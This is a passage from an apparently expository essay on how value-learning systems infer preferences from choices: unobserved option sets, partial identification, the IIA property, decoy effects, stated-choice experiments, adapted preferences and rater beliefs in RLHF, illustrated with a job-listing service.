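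They also show when the ambiguity disappears. If enough money would persuade almost any woman with access to take an office job, then as pay rises without limit, the share of women in office work approaches the share with access, which is 15 per cent in the first explanation above and 60 per cent in the second. Nobody can offer unlimited pay, but if the share levelled off far below 100 per cent as pay rose, we would have some reason to think that many women lacked the option. The housewives in the World Bank post, who preferred low-paid home work to an office job at five times the pay, may have lacked it in this sense, or they may have objected to office work so strongly that no realistic wage would have persuaded them.

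For some purposes the ambiguity doesn't matter. Bhattacharya and Martin prove that a price rise causes the same losses under either explanation, as long as people go on considering the same options. A tax official can therefore often ignore the ambiguity, but a value learner that decides which jobs to show people can't, because its decision changes which options they consider.

### Using repeated choices

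Several choices by the same person may reveal more about their options than one choice. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2019) infers option sets from repeated purchases of breakfast cereal. A shopper who keeps switching between two brands is probably considering only those two. The method needs at least three choices by each person, made while that person's option set stays the same.

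It also assumes that people sometimes choose every option they have, which rules out a woman who could take an office job but never does. The softmax rule makes a weaker version of the same assumption. If office work were on offer and worth 0 to her, she would pick it about one time in six, so the chance of her making 20 choices without picking it would be only 3 per cent. If it were worth −5, she would pick it less than once in 700 choices. A long record without office work is therefore good evidence against mild dislike, but it can't show whether she strongly dislikes office work or doesn't have the option.

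A learner could instead calculate the result for every possible option set, but 30 jobs give more than a billion sets. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) describes the shortcut of building the set from what the person, or similar people, chose before. Under the softmax rule, the learner can safely compare those options with each other because the relative odds of two options don't depend on what else is available. The service can learn that the woman prefers home work to no paid work without knowing whether she could have had an office job, but it learns nothing about how she would rank the office job.

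### Reporting a range

Barseghyan and colleagues accept that the data may not give a single answer. They studied 111,890 American households that bought car insurance and chose a deductible, the part of a claim the household pays itself. Their insurer offered five deductibles, from $100 to $1,000, but nobody recorded which of them each household saw or could afford. For example, some households may have ignored high deductibles because they didn't have that much cash.

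Barseghyan and colleagues assumed only that each household chose from at least three of the five options. At most two options could then have been missing, so each household must have picked one of its top three. This limits how much the households can have disliked risk. The average household would have paid between $62 and $307 more than the expected loss of $100 to avoid a 10 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Two models that specified how the option sets arose gave much more precise estimates, of about $116 and $213, but these differ by nearly $100, so much of their precision came from the assumptions.

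They also found that their model could explain the choices only if at least 76 per cent of the households had limited option sets. One reason is that 15 per cent chose the $200 deductible, although either $100 or $250 was a better deal for almost every household.

The same method shows how little the job service knows. Suppose 80 per cent of the women choose home work, 20 per cent have no paid work and none choose an office job. If we ignore the randomness in the softmax rule and assume that each woman had at least two of the three options, at most 20 per cent can rank home work last. But the share who would most like office work could be anything from none to all, since every woman might have lacked that option. If the service assumes only that each woman had at least one option, the share who rank home work last could also be anything from none to all.

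Economists call a range like this *partial identification*. Molinari's review of the field, *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), describes starting with what the data show alone, then adding assumptions and reporting how each one changes the range. A value learner could do the same. For the woman, it would record that the value of office work is unknown, but probably near 0 if she had an office offer on all five occasions. An engineer who later discovered that the office had never hired women would know to discard the estimate near 0.

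### When the service itself picks the options

Recording every listing it shows helps a company avoid these problems, but Wang points out that the record can still mislead if the company shows different options to people with different tastes. In his example, half the users of a delivery app love sushi and half love pizza. The app adds an expensive sushi restaurant that nobody orders from, and shows it mostly to sushi lovers. Among users who see it, 90 per cent order from the original sushi restaurant, compared with 10 per cent of those who don't see it. The new restaurant seems to have increased orders from the original one, although it changed nobody's order.

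Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, found evidence of this problem in surveys of how people in San Francisco travel to work and to the shops. The problem would be common on job services because they usually show people jobs like the ones they clicked on before.

Suppose the service shows office jobs to the 20 per cent of women it predicts will like them, and 70 per cent of those women choose one. That 70 per cent describes only the women who saw the listings, and those who chose an office job make up 14 per cent of all women. The other 80 per cent never had the choice, so the share of all women who would choose office work could be anywhere from 14 to 94 per cent. Wang gives a general method for calculating such limits from a log of how often people saw each set of options and what they chose. The company can narrow the range by showing office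 jobs to some women at random, provided those women could actually take them.

### Recording what was available

The service has to check at least four kinds of access to establish whether the woman could have taken a listed job, because the listing shows only that she could have clicked on it.

| Access | What to find out | Where to look besides her own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Did the law and the employer's rules allow her to take the job? | Hiring rules, and whether the office has ever hired anyone like her |
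| Financial | Could she cover the costs before her first wage? | Fares, child care, clothes and savings |
| Social | Could anyone have stopped her, or punished her for taking it? | What happened to other women who took such jobs |
| Mental | Did she know about the job and think of it as possible for her? | Listings she opened, searches and applications |

The service should begin with a full list of possible options, including informal work and no paid work, because leaving out an option she had can turn a B2 error into a B3 error. Each time she chooses, it should mark every option as available, unavailable or unknown, at the time if possible, since an office that hires women today may not have done so last year. It should also record how long each option has been open to her, because a woman who has had access to office work since school is less likely to have an adapted preference against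 it than one who got access last week.

Some barriers make an option worse without removing it. If her parents would stop speaking to her for taking the office job, she could still take it, and the service might reasonably list it as available. But the service should then list it as "office work and a break with her parents". Her refusal shows that she prefers home work to that combination, but she might still choose the office job if her parents had no objection.

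Mental access is the hardest to check. A woman may say she never considered office work when in fact she dislikes it, and her answer then describes her tastes rather than her options. *Consistent estimation in logit models*, citing Horowitz and Louviere, warns against treating what people say they considered as a separate step before the choice. Neutral questions may help, such as asking her to name the jobs she knew about before asking which she liked. Freedman and colleagues suggest a robot might also check its assumed option set with the person when a choice looks odd.

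Many entries will remain unknown. For these, the service can run its calculation with and without the option. If the results are similar, it doesn't need to investigate further. For the woman who chose home work five times, the calculation gives 135 to 1 with the office job included and 1 to 1 without it, so a phone call to ask whether the office hires women would be more useful than observing another five choices.

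## Predicting the choice from a larger option set

If the phone call confirms that no office would have hired the woman, the service can try to predict what she would have chosen with an office job on offer. It describes each option by attributes such as pay, hours and whether the work is at home, and estimates from her past choices how much each attribute matters to her. It adds up the office job's attributes, weighted by these estimates, to get a utility. It then uses the softmax formula to compute how often she would pick the office job, home work or no paid work, and compares the result with her statement that she doesn't want office work. If the service was wrong about her original options, in any of the ways that Freedman and colleagues classify, its estimates are wrong even before it adds the office job.

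The economist Daniel McFadden used this method in the early 1970s to predict how many people would use BART, a rail system then under construction around San Francisco. As he recounts in Access Magazine, his team surveyed travellers in 1972 and 1973, modelled how each person chose among the existing ways to travel, and forecast that BART would carry 6.3 per cent of trips to work. The official forecast was about 15 per cent. In 1975 the actual share was 6.2 per cent. McFadden adds that the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons", because it overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would keep using the bus.

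BART was new, but travellers had already shown how they traded money against time when they chose between cars and buses. Office work is different for the woman. Suppose the office pays a quarter more than her home job and is otherwise the same apart from the place. If the home jobs she chose from paid different amounts, the service can estimate what the extra pay is worth to her, say 1.01. The utility of the office job is then

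$$u_{\text{office}} = 1.39 + 1.01 + a = 2.4 + a$$

where 1.39 is the utility of home work and $a$ is the effect of working away from home. If she doesn't mind where she works, $a$ is 0, the office is worth 2.4, and she would pick it 11/(11 + 4 + 1), or 69 per cent, of the time. If working away from home costs her 2.4, the office is worth 0 and she would pick it 17 per cent of the time.

Her past choices don't determine the value of $a$, because no past option involved working away from home. If the model describes jobs only by pay and hours, it treats $a$ as 0. The service will then report that she would take the office job 69 per cent of the time, and will be wrong about what she wants.

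The service could estimate $a$ from other women who have chosen between home and office jobs. But these women may differ from her, either because women who disliked offices never looked for office jobs or because working in an office changed their tastes.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The arithmetic above also relies on a property of the softmax rule. When we divide the probability of home work by the probability of no paid work, the sum in the denominator cancels:

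$$\frac{P(\text{home} \mid S)}{P(\text{none} \mid S)} = \frac{e^{1.39}}{e^0} = 4$$

The odds are 4 to 1 whatever else is in the option set $S$. Economists call this property *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA). *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* defines it as the requirement that the relative odds of two options stay the same when other options are added or removed.

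Under IIA, a new option reduces the share of every existing option by the same proportion. If the office is worth 2.4, the share choosing home work falls from 80 per cent to 25 and the share with no paid work falls from 20 to 6, a drop of 69 per cent in each. But an office job might appeal mainly to women who already want paid work, and much less to women who are caring for a sick parent.

The property causes more obvious trouble with duplicates. Suppose the service adds a second home job that is identical to the first. The predicted share in home work rises from 4/(4 + 1), or 80 per cent, to

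$$\frac{4 + 4}{4 + 4 + 1} \approx 89\%$$

although the woman has been offered nothing new. Transport economists know this as the red bus/blue bus paradox, which Bierlaire, in *Nested logit*, uses to introduce the subject. If a city paints half its buses blue, nobody has a new reason to leave their car at home, but the softmax rule predicts that some people will.

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) explains where the error comes from. The softmax rule follows if each person picks the option with the highest score, where the score is the option's utility plus a random amount. That amount is drawn separately for each option from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and it stands for everything about the person and the occasion that the utility leaves out. A second identical home job gets its own draw, so home work has two chances to beat no paid work. But whatever makes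 a woman want one of the jobs on a given day would make her want the other too.

Duplicate options can reverse the result of an option-set test. If the office is worth 2.4 to the first woman but the service lists it beside ten identical home jobs, the predicted share for the office is 11/(11 + 40 + 1), or 21 per cent, instead of the 69 per cent predicted with one home job. If the office is worth 0 to the second woman and the service lists ten identical office jobs beside one home job, the predicted share is 10/(10 + 4 + 1), or 67 per cent, instead of the 17 per cent predicted with one office job. An engineer who didn't remove the duplicates would probably conclude that the first woman doesn't want office work and the second does.

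The same error affects how chatbots learn from ratings. Xu and colleagues consider raters who see one reply from GPT-3.5, which tends to be brief, and three from GPT-4, which tend to be more informative. Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer the informative style. Those raters split their choices among three similar replies, so each of these gets about 23 per cent of all choices, while the brief reply gets 30 per cent. A learner that uses the softmax rule therefore gives the brief reply the highest score, although most raters prefer the informative style. In their experiment, the learned scores favoured GPT-3.5 even when a large majority of raters preferred GPT-4. When raters saw one reply from each model, the learned scores ranked the two models correctly.

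The problem remains when raters compare only two replies at a time, if they disagree with each other. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies the standard learning method, which ranks replies by how often they win on average against all the others. If someone adds several near copies of one reply, every other reply is compared with it more often, and those that do well against it move up the ranking even though no rater's opinion has changed. A job service that learned from pairs of listings would have the same problem if it held fifty nearly identical advertisements for data entry at home.

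### Three repairs and what they assume

*Nested logit* puts similar options into groups and lets the options in a group share part of their random draw. The weight of a group is

$$\Big(\sum_{i \in G} e^{u_i/\lambda}\Big)^{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the formula is the ordinary softmax rule, and near 0 identical options count as one. With two identical home jobs and $\lambda$ at 0.5, the weight of home work is $4\sqrt{2}$, or 5.7, and its predicted share is 85 per cent. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the share returns to 80.

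The engineer has to choose the groups, and this choice can affect the prediction more than the utilities do. Suppose the office job has a utility of 0 for the woman and $\lambda$ is 0.5. If the engineer groups home work and office work together as paid work, the model predicts that she picks the office 5 per cent of the time. If the engineer instead groups home work with no paid work, since she stays at home either way, and refits the model to her record, the prediction is 31 per cent. Both models give her an 80 per cent chance of picking home work when there is no office job, so the engineer can't use her record to choose between the groupings.

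Nested logit keeps another odd property, which Steenburgh (2008) identified in *The Invariant Proportion of Substitution Property (IPS) of Discrete-Choice Models*. When an option improves, the proportion of its new takers that the model predicts will come from each rival does not depend on which attribute improved. Suppose the model predicts that if the office raised its pay, three quarters of the new recruits would come from home work. It would have to predict the same proportion if the office shortened its hours instead, though shorter hours might attract quite different women.

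*Mixed logit* lets utilities differ between people and averages the softmax probabilities over them. Suppose 80 per cent of the women in a district almost always choose home work and the other 20 per cent almost never do. Adding a second home job then leaves the total share choosing home work at 80 per cent, as it should. But if every woman in the district picks home work 8 times in 10, the model still predicts 89 per cent, as before, because each woman's choices follow the softmax rule. This second case applies to the woman in the example, because the 80 per cent describes her own choices.

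The averaging also requires a guess about how tastes vary across people. *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (2026) explains that several mixtures of tastes can fit the same data and still predict different shares for a new option set. The analyst therefore gets a range for the new share, even when no attribute like $a$ is missing. A close fit to past shares is weak evidence that a model will predict the new share well. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) compares the three models on simulated markets and finds that the richer ones match market shares better but are no better at capturing how demand responds to prices. The option-set test depends on the second ability, because it requires predicting what people would choose if their options changed.

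In the robotics paper *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) divide each option's weight by a measure of how many similar options surround it, instead of using groups. Two identical home jobs then get a weight of 2 each instead of 4, and the predicted share stays at 80 per cent.

In an online test of the rule, 77 people each chose a path around an obstacle on a grid. Some saw a grid with one good path on each side, and 47.5 per cent of them went left. The others saw the same grid with two more good paths on the right. The softmax rule predicted that 23 per cent of this second group would go left, and the similarity rule predicted 47.5 per cent. The actual figure was 41 per cent, which is closer to the similarity rule's prediction. The extra paths may still have drawn a few people to the right, and the group of 37 was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

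The rule works only if the designer measures similarity in roughly the way people do. People saw the three paths on the right as alike because they all passed the obstacle on the same side, although the side had no effect on how good a path was. In Bobu and colleagues' simulations, the rule still did better than softmax when the robot lacked this kind of information, but they warn that it could do worse if the missing information mattered enough. A job service that measured similarity by pay and hours might treat an office job as a near copy of a home job, and so discount the one option the test is about.

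### When a new option changes the ranking of the old ones

In all the softmax, nested and mixed models above, adding an option can't raise the share of people who choose any of the old ones. Economists call this condition *regularity*, and it is weaker than IIA. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* recounts how Huber, Payne and Puto showed that people violate it.

In the attraction effect, the new option is a decoy that is clearly worse than one of the old options but not clearly worse than the other. Suppose 20 per cent of women choose an office job over a home job. The service then adds a second office job with lower pay and a longer commute, which almost nobody wants. If the share choosing the original office job rises to 30 per cent, the rise is an attraction effect. The second office job makes the original look better, but gives the women no useful information about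 how the original compares with working at home.

*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) describes the compromise effect as the tendency of a moderate option to become the most popular choice once it has a more extreme one on each side. Adding an office job could produce this effect by accident. Having no paid work leaves the woman all her time and no income, while the office job offers the most money and the least freedom. Home work lies between them. Some women may therefore choose home work because the office job makes it look moderate, and the company would take their refusal of the office job as evidence of a stronger preference for home work than they had.

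People show these effects outside the laboratory too. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* found an attraction effect in a large set of wine purchases in Britain. Shoppers favoured wines that were both better and cheaper than others on offer, but this tendency was much weaker among people who bought wine often. *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour* found an attraction effect and a weaker compromise effect in an experiment with gambles. *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* reports decoy effects from a third option that people could see but not choose, so a listing marked "position filled" might change which of the remaining jobs a woman picks.

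A model can allow for such effects by letting an option's utility depend on what accompanies it. *DeepHalo* (2026) writes the utility of option $j$ in the set $S$ as

$$u_j(S) = v_j + \sum_{k} v_{jk} + \dots$$

where $v_j$ is what the option is worth on its own, $v_{jk}$ is the effect of having option $k$ beside it, and the dots stand for the effects of larger combinations. The drawback is the number of terms. The service can't estimate the effect of the office job on home work from choices in which there was no office job, so the new formula adds another unknown to $a$. An AI model that the service used to make the prediction might add effects of its own, since *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) found that even an unrelated extra option shifted one such model's odds.

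Another explanation for a changed ranking is that people notice different things in different sets. Akgün and Gerasimou (2026), in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, analyse a person who picks $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$ and $z$ over $x$, and picks $x$ when all three are on offer. No single ranking fits these four choices, but 12 versions of a model in which people first draw up a shortlist do, as do 17 versions of two models in which people overlook some options. The versions differ on which option the person likes best. A company that explained a reversal in this way could therefore have a model that fits the woman's choices perfectly and still not know whether she preferred the office.

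A context effect can look like the lifting of an adaptation, because in both cases a preference changes after the option set grows. A context effect that reversed a strict ranking would also violate Elster's formal condition. The company can use its next step to tell the two apart.

| What the company does | Context effect | Lifted adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the option and asks at once | The shift appears immediately | Little or no shift yet |
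| Lets the woman live with the option for some months | The shift probably weakens as she gets to know the jobs | The shift grows |
| Takes the option away again | The shift vanishes at once | The shift persists or fades slowly |
| Swaps in a poor home job as the decoy | The shift now favours the good home job | No shift towards home work |

The second row rests partly on the wine data, which are weaker evidence than a trial because frequent wine buyers may have been more careful shoppers from the start. The test in the last row is the easiest to run, because it only requires changing the listings. To test for the compromise effect, the company could add a better-paid office job with very long hours, which would make the ordinary office job the middle option. If many women then moved to the ordinary office job, their earlier refusals would reflect the list of options more than their view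 of office work.

An immediate rise in the share choosing the added option itself usually needs neither explanation, since the women may simply have lacked it.

### Stated-choice experiments

To learn $a$, the service needs choices in which the place of work varies. It can get them from a *stated-choice experiment*, in which researchers describe imaginary jobs with varying attributes and ask people which they would take.

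The service might show the woman invented pairs of jobs, one at home and one away, with the same pay and hours. If $a$ is 0, she would pick the job away from home half the time. If $a$ is −2.4, she would pick it about 8 per cent of the time. Over 16 such pairs, she would pick it about 8 times in the first case and about once in the second, so a few minutes of questions could separate two values that years of her past choices can't. By varying the pay as well, the service could express $a$ in money. Since a quarter more pay is worth 1.01 to her, if $a$ is −2.4 she would need about 60 per cent more pay in the job away from home to be indifferent between the two.

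Wiswall and Zafar (2016), in *Preference for the Workplace, Human Capital, and Gender*, ran an experiment of this kind with 247 students at New York University. Each student saw 16 scenarios with three jobs in each and gave the percentage chance of choosing each job at age 30. In each scenario, the jobs varied in pay and three other attributes, such as weekly hours, the chance of being fired and whether part-time work was possible. The researchers told the students that the jobs were otherwise identical, and left out any job that was better or worse than another in every respect, which removes the decoys that cause the attraction effect.

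Percentages carry more information than a single pick, because they show how close the second and third choices came. Each student supplied 32 usable comparisons, enough for Wiswall and Zafar to estimate that student's tastes separately. They didn't have to assume how tastes vary across people, as they would have with a mixed logit. The usual assumption, a symmetrical bell curve, was wrong for nearly every attribute.

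On average, women would give up 7.3 per cent of their pay for the option to work part time, compared with 1 per cent for men. Women would also give up 4 per cent to lower the chance of being fired by one percentage point, and men 0.6 per cent. About four years later, the researchers asked some of the students about their actual jobs and found that those who had wanted flexible hours were more likely to have them. That is encouraging, although the students were unusually able and mostly well off, and many could probably get the jobs they wanted.

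The made-up jobs avoid two problems with real job records. First, attributes occur together. Office jobs may pay more and also have longer hours, so an analyst who hasn't recorded the hours will think women dislike the office when they dislike the hours. Second, employers decide whom to hire. Wiswall and Zafar note that a job a person was never offered looks, in the data, like a job with a hidden attribute so bad that she would never take it. In the experiment, the researchers choose the attributes and every listed job is available to every student, so neither problem arises.

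*Preferences and the Puzzle of Female Labor Force Participation* (Majbouri, 2025) applies the method to women's employment, where the difference between tastes and access matters a great deal. In the Middle East and North Africa, women's education has risen for decades, but only about a fifth of women are in the labour force. Custom in Egypt lets a husband forbid his wife to work, so the jobs Egyptian women hold reflect their husbands' preferences as well as their own.

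Majbouri ran an online survey of 545 women and 635 men in Egyptian cities. Each woman answered seven questions about which of two jobs she would prefer for herself. The jobs differed in whether they were full time, whether they were in government and whether the workplace included men. The pay varied at random around her actual wage or, if she had no job, around the lowest wage she would accept. Men answered the same questions about jobs for their wives or future wives. Majbouri analysed the answers with a mixed logit, on the grounds that IIA was unlikely to hold for jobs that differ in so many ways.

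Egyptian women on average did not care whether they worked alongside men. Men wanted 77 per cent more pay before they would choose a job in a mixed workplace for their wives, while women guessed that their husbands would want about 10 per cent more. A value learner that saw only employment records might conclude that Egyptian women dislike mixed workplaces, when it is mostly their husbands who do. Many of these women seem to be absent from mixed workplaces because their option set excludes such jobs, not because they dislike them.

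Varying an attribute at random helps only over the range in which it varies, and this limit would apply to the job service as well as to the experiment. The pay for a mixed workplace never rose by more than 30 per cent, so the figure of 77 per cent is an extrapolation that depends on the model being right about offers nobody saw. Majbouri reports that no men without a college education chose the mixed workplace at any pay rise tested. Their answers show that they wanted more than 30 per cent, but not how much more. Majbouri suggests that a future survey might go up to 150 per cent.

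Each respondent also had to pick one of the two jobs, so the answers can predict which job a woman would prefer if she worked, but not whether she would rather have no job. The service would need to offer "no paid work" as an option in its questions to predict a share like the 69 per cent above.

### What fixed utilities leave out

Suppose the service runs its experiment and finds that $a$ is −2.4. It then predicts that the woman would choose the office 17 per cent of the time, which agrees with her statement that she doesn't want office work. This result still doesn't show whether her preference is adapted, because the experiment measures only her current tastes.

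Every model so far treats those tastes as fixed. Nested logit changes how similar options compete, and mixed logit lets tastes differ from one woman to another. *DeepHalo* lets the utility of home work depend on the other options, but only those on the list today. To represent an adapted preference, the model would need utilities that also depend on the options a person has lived with, such as $u_j(S, H)$, where $H$ is her history. Without $H$, the calculation adds the office job to her list but keeps the tastes she had when that job wasn't available.

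The method can therefore find a missing option. If her answers show that $a$ is near 0, the service has good reason to think she would take an office job, whatever she says about offices in general. But when the predicted share is low, the service can't rule out an adapted preference, however accurately it has measured $a$.

Majbouri found that college-educated women who had jobs would accept 12 per cent less pay to work alongside men, while those without jobs had no clear preference either way. Women who like mixed workplaces may be more likely to take jobs, or women may come to like mixed workplaces by working in them. If the second explanation is right, the answers of women without jobs understate how much they would like such a workplace after a year in one. A survey that questions each woman once can't separate these explanations. Wiswall and Zafar similarly warn that their students'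 preferences might change once they started work.

The size of the error depends on how far tastes would move. Suppose, as before, that the value of office work to the woman starts at 0 and that each six months in the office closes half the remaining gap to 2.4. After a year, the value would be 1.8, and she would choose office work 55 per cent of the time from the full set of three options. The fixed model would still predict 17 per cent. If the service then hid office jobs from her, her choices would never reveal the error.

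## Predicting the choice under corrected beliefs

The prediction that the woman would choose office work 17 per cent of the time also assumes that her beliefs stay the same. If she refuses office jobs because she is wrong about them, the prediction for an added office job will reflect the same mistake. To run the information test by prediction, the service needs to model her beliefs separately from her wants, so that it can correct the beliefs in the model and leave the wants unchanged.

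Suppose an office job can go well or badly. It is worth 3 to her if it goes well and −3 if it goes badly, for instance because the manager harasses her. If she thinks the chance of its going badly is $p$, its expected utility is

$$u_{\text{office}} = 3(1 - p) - 3p = 3 - 6p$$

She believes the risk is 50 per cent, so the office is worth 0 to her and she picks it over home work 20 per cent of the time. The true risk is 10 per cent. The service replaces 0.5 with 0.1, keeps the utilities of 3 and −3, and gets a utility of 2.4 for the office. The softmax rule then predicts that she would pick the office 73 per cent of the time. Even a partial correction, to 27 per cent, would make her as likely to pick the office as home work.

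The calculation assumes that her wants stay the same when her belief changes, but they may not. If someone proved to Elster's fox that the grapes were sweet, he might find another fault with them. A woman who came to think badly of offices because none would hire her might do the same, and then 73 per cent would be too high.

### The same refusals without a false belief

Another woman might know that the risk is 10 per cent and also dread a bad outcome at −3, but value a good outcome at only one third. For her the office is worth

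$$0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{3} - 0.1 \times 3 = 0$$

She too picks the office 20 per cent of the time, and correct information changes nothing, because she already has it. Many other combinations of risk and value also give 0:

| Risk she believes in | Value of a job that goes well | Picks the office now | Predicted once she believes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1/3 | 20% | 20% |
| 25% | 1 | 20% | 31% |
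| 50% | 3 | 20% | 73% |
| 60% | 4.5 | 20% | 91% |

If the service knows only that she picks the office 20 per cent of the time, the information test could have any result from no change to her almost certainly picking it. This is one case of a proven general result that behaviour alone does not determine preferences.

Economists and AI researchers usually get around this by making an assumption about beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods from both fields for using a series of choices to infer what people want. The AI version, *inverse reinforcement learning*, looks for a *reward function*, which gives each situation and action a number for how much the person wants it. The methods assume that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs about what their actions lead to. Even with that assumption, several reward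 functions can explain the same behaviour.

If the job service assumes that the woman knows the true risk, it will always choose the first row of the table and predict that information makes no difference to her, whatever she believes. So a service can't run an information test with a model that assumes people's beliefs are correct.

### Inferring beliefs along with goals

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes an early program that infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and weakness for temptation together. The program calculates how likely the person's actions would be under many combinations of the three. In one example, a person takes a roundabout route through a small grid of streets and ends up at a vegetarian café. He may have wanted noodles and not known that the noodle shop was closed, or he may have wanted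 the café all along and taken the long way to avoid a doughnut shop. The program gives each explanation a probability.

Evans and colleagues showed this route to 40 people and asked them to explain it. The three kinds of explanation they found most likely were also the program's top three. This shows that the program's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but not that either are correct, because the walker was imaginary and had no real preferences to check against. The program also can't help with the four women in the table, because all four rows fit the choices equally well and its initial probabilities would stay the same.

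Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, begin with tasks where the goal is already known. Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. Since everyone was trying to land, the researchers could infer from their steering what they wrongly believed about the controls. They played as if gravity were weaker than it was, and often crashed. The researchers' program then inferred from each command what the player expected to happen, and steered the craft to make it happen. Players crashed less often, and their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

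Knowing a player's goal may not be enough to infer their beliefs if the goal is always the same target, because the program can fit every move by assuming the player thinks all the buttons lead there. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several targets, or assumed that people's beliefs were not too far from the truth. In a simulation, a rival method for learning goals and beliefs at the same time did much worse.

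To copy this approach, the job service would need choices where it already knows what the woman wants. Suppose two routes to her sister's house take equally long, and she always avoids the one that passes the office after dark. She probably thinks that street is dangerous. Knowing this would help if her fear is about the journey, but it wouldn't show what she expects from a manager. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that both methods assume the way people act stays fixed, which would be wrong for a woman who learns the risk as she works.

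### Comparing outcomes instead of actions

A learner can get more information about people's goals if they judge outcomes as well as choose actions. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider someone who says which of two short clips of a robot on a grid is better. The person wants the robot to reach treasure quickly. In one clip it moves towards the treasure, and in the other it moves to the left-hand edge of the grid. A person who wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right will prefer the second clip. A learner that assumes the person knows how the grid works would conclude that the person likes the left-hand edge. The job service makes the same mistake if it concludes that a woman who overestimates the risk must care little about a job that goes well.

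Marklund and Van Roy instead give each clip the score

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

Here $r$ is the reward for each step in the clip, and $V$ is how well the person expects things to go from where the clip ends. They call the total the *bootstrapped return*. The person's goals are in $r$, and any false beliefs about the future affect only $V$. The learner fits both to the person's choices, then keeps $r$ and uses its own knowledge of the world to work out how to get what the person wants.

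Their proof that this works rests on two axioms. The first is that some reward function describes the person's preferences among complete futures. The second is that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. The person must imagine every future by the same rules, though those rules can be false. The person must also think that the end of a clip affects what happens only for a while, not how often things happen in the long run. If both axioms hold, some pair of $r$ and $V$ explains all the person's choices between clips, and the $r$ in any such pair gives their true ranking of futures.

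The last condition could easily fail for the job service. A woman who thinks a month in an office would ruin her reputation for life does not believe the effects are temporary, so the theorem does not apply to her.

The method can also need a lot of data. In a simulation, two people wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5-by-5 grid, but one of them thought it could pass through the walls. The learner recovered the shared goal from either person's choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both clips in a comparison ended in the same place, because $V$ was then the same for both and cancelled out.

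The job service could use this cancellation by asking the woman to compare a month of home work with a month in an office where everything goes well. She would return to her present situation after either one. For simplicity, suppose the utilities in the table apply to a month of work. A woman who values a good outcome at 3 would then pick the office month 83 per cent of the time, and one who values it at one third would pick it 26 per cent of the time. Their fears about offices would not affect these choices, provided they accept that this month goes well.

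Two limits remain. First, people may not score clips in this way. They may instead compare each action with the best one available, and Marklund and Van Roy show that if people are wrong about which action is best, the bootstrapped model can also learn the wrong goals. Second, like a stated-choice experiment, the method measures only a person's current goals, so it can't show whether those goals are adapted.

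### What raters believe about the AI

False beliefs can also distort the ratings used in RLHF. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, study what raters believe about the ability of the AI they help train. In their example, a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly may prefer the cliff road. If the car is less skilful than the rater believes, it may drive off the cliff after being trained on that rating.

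In their *belief-based preference model*, a rater compares two clips by the softmax rule and gives each the score

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t A^{b}(s_t, a_t)$$

$A^b$ is the *advantage* of an action, meaning how much better it is than what the AI would usually do in that situation, calculated as if the AI were as capable as the rater believes. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. Correcting the rater's belief about the AI changes $A^b$ and therefore the predicted rating, just as correcting the woman's belief about the risk changes her predicted choice.

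Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on how much harm a wrong belief can do. Let $J^*$ be the average total reward of the best AI that any ratings of the same clips could produce, and let $\delta$ be the largest error in the rater's belief about the value of an action. The AI trained on the rater's answers then earns at least

$$J^* - \frac{\delta}{1 - \gamma}$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.9, an error of 1 can cause a loss of at most 10. At 0.99 the loss can reach 100, so the guarantee is weak when distant consequences matter. The proof also assumes that raters never answer at random, that each clip is one step long, and that the AI follows every rating and stores a separate decision for each situation. The guarantee doesn't cover chatbots because they are neural networks, which don't store decisions separately, so a wrong rating in one situation can change what they do in others.

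In a simulated grid with cliffs, an AI usually did better when raters had more accurate beliefs about how often it moved at random. An AI that never moved at random scored 7.9 on average when raters knew this, and 3.5 when they thought it did so half the time. But an AI that moved at random 10 per cent of the time scored higher with raters who thought it never did (3.1) than with raters who knew the truth (1.5).

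To check whether beliefs affect real ratings, Dandekar and colleagues showed people videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first saw the car drive safely, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no such video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each pair showing a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the analysis used 46 from each group.

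People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious drives more than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The researchers call the effect small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). Ignoring ties, if we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash would have the stronger preference for cautious drives about two times in three. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video.

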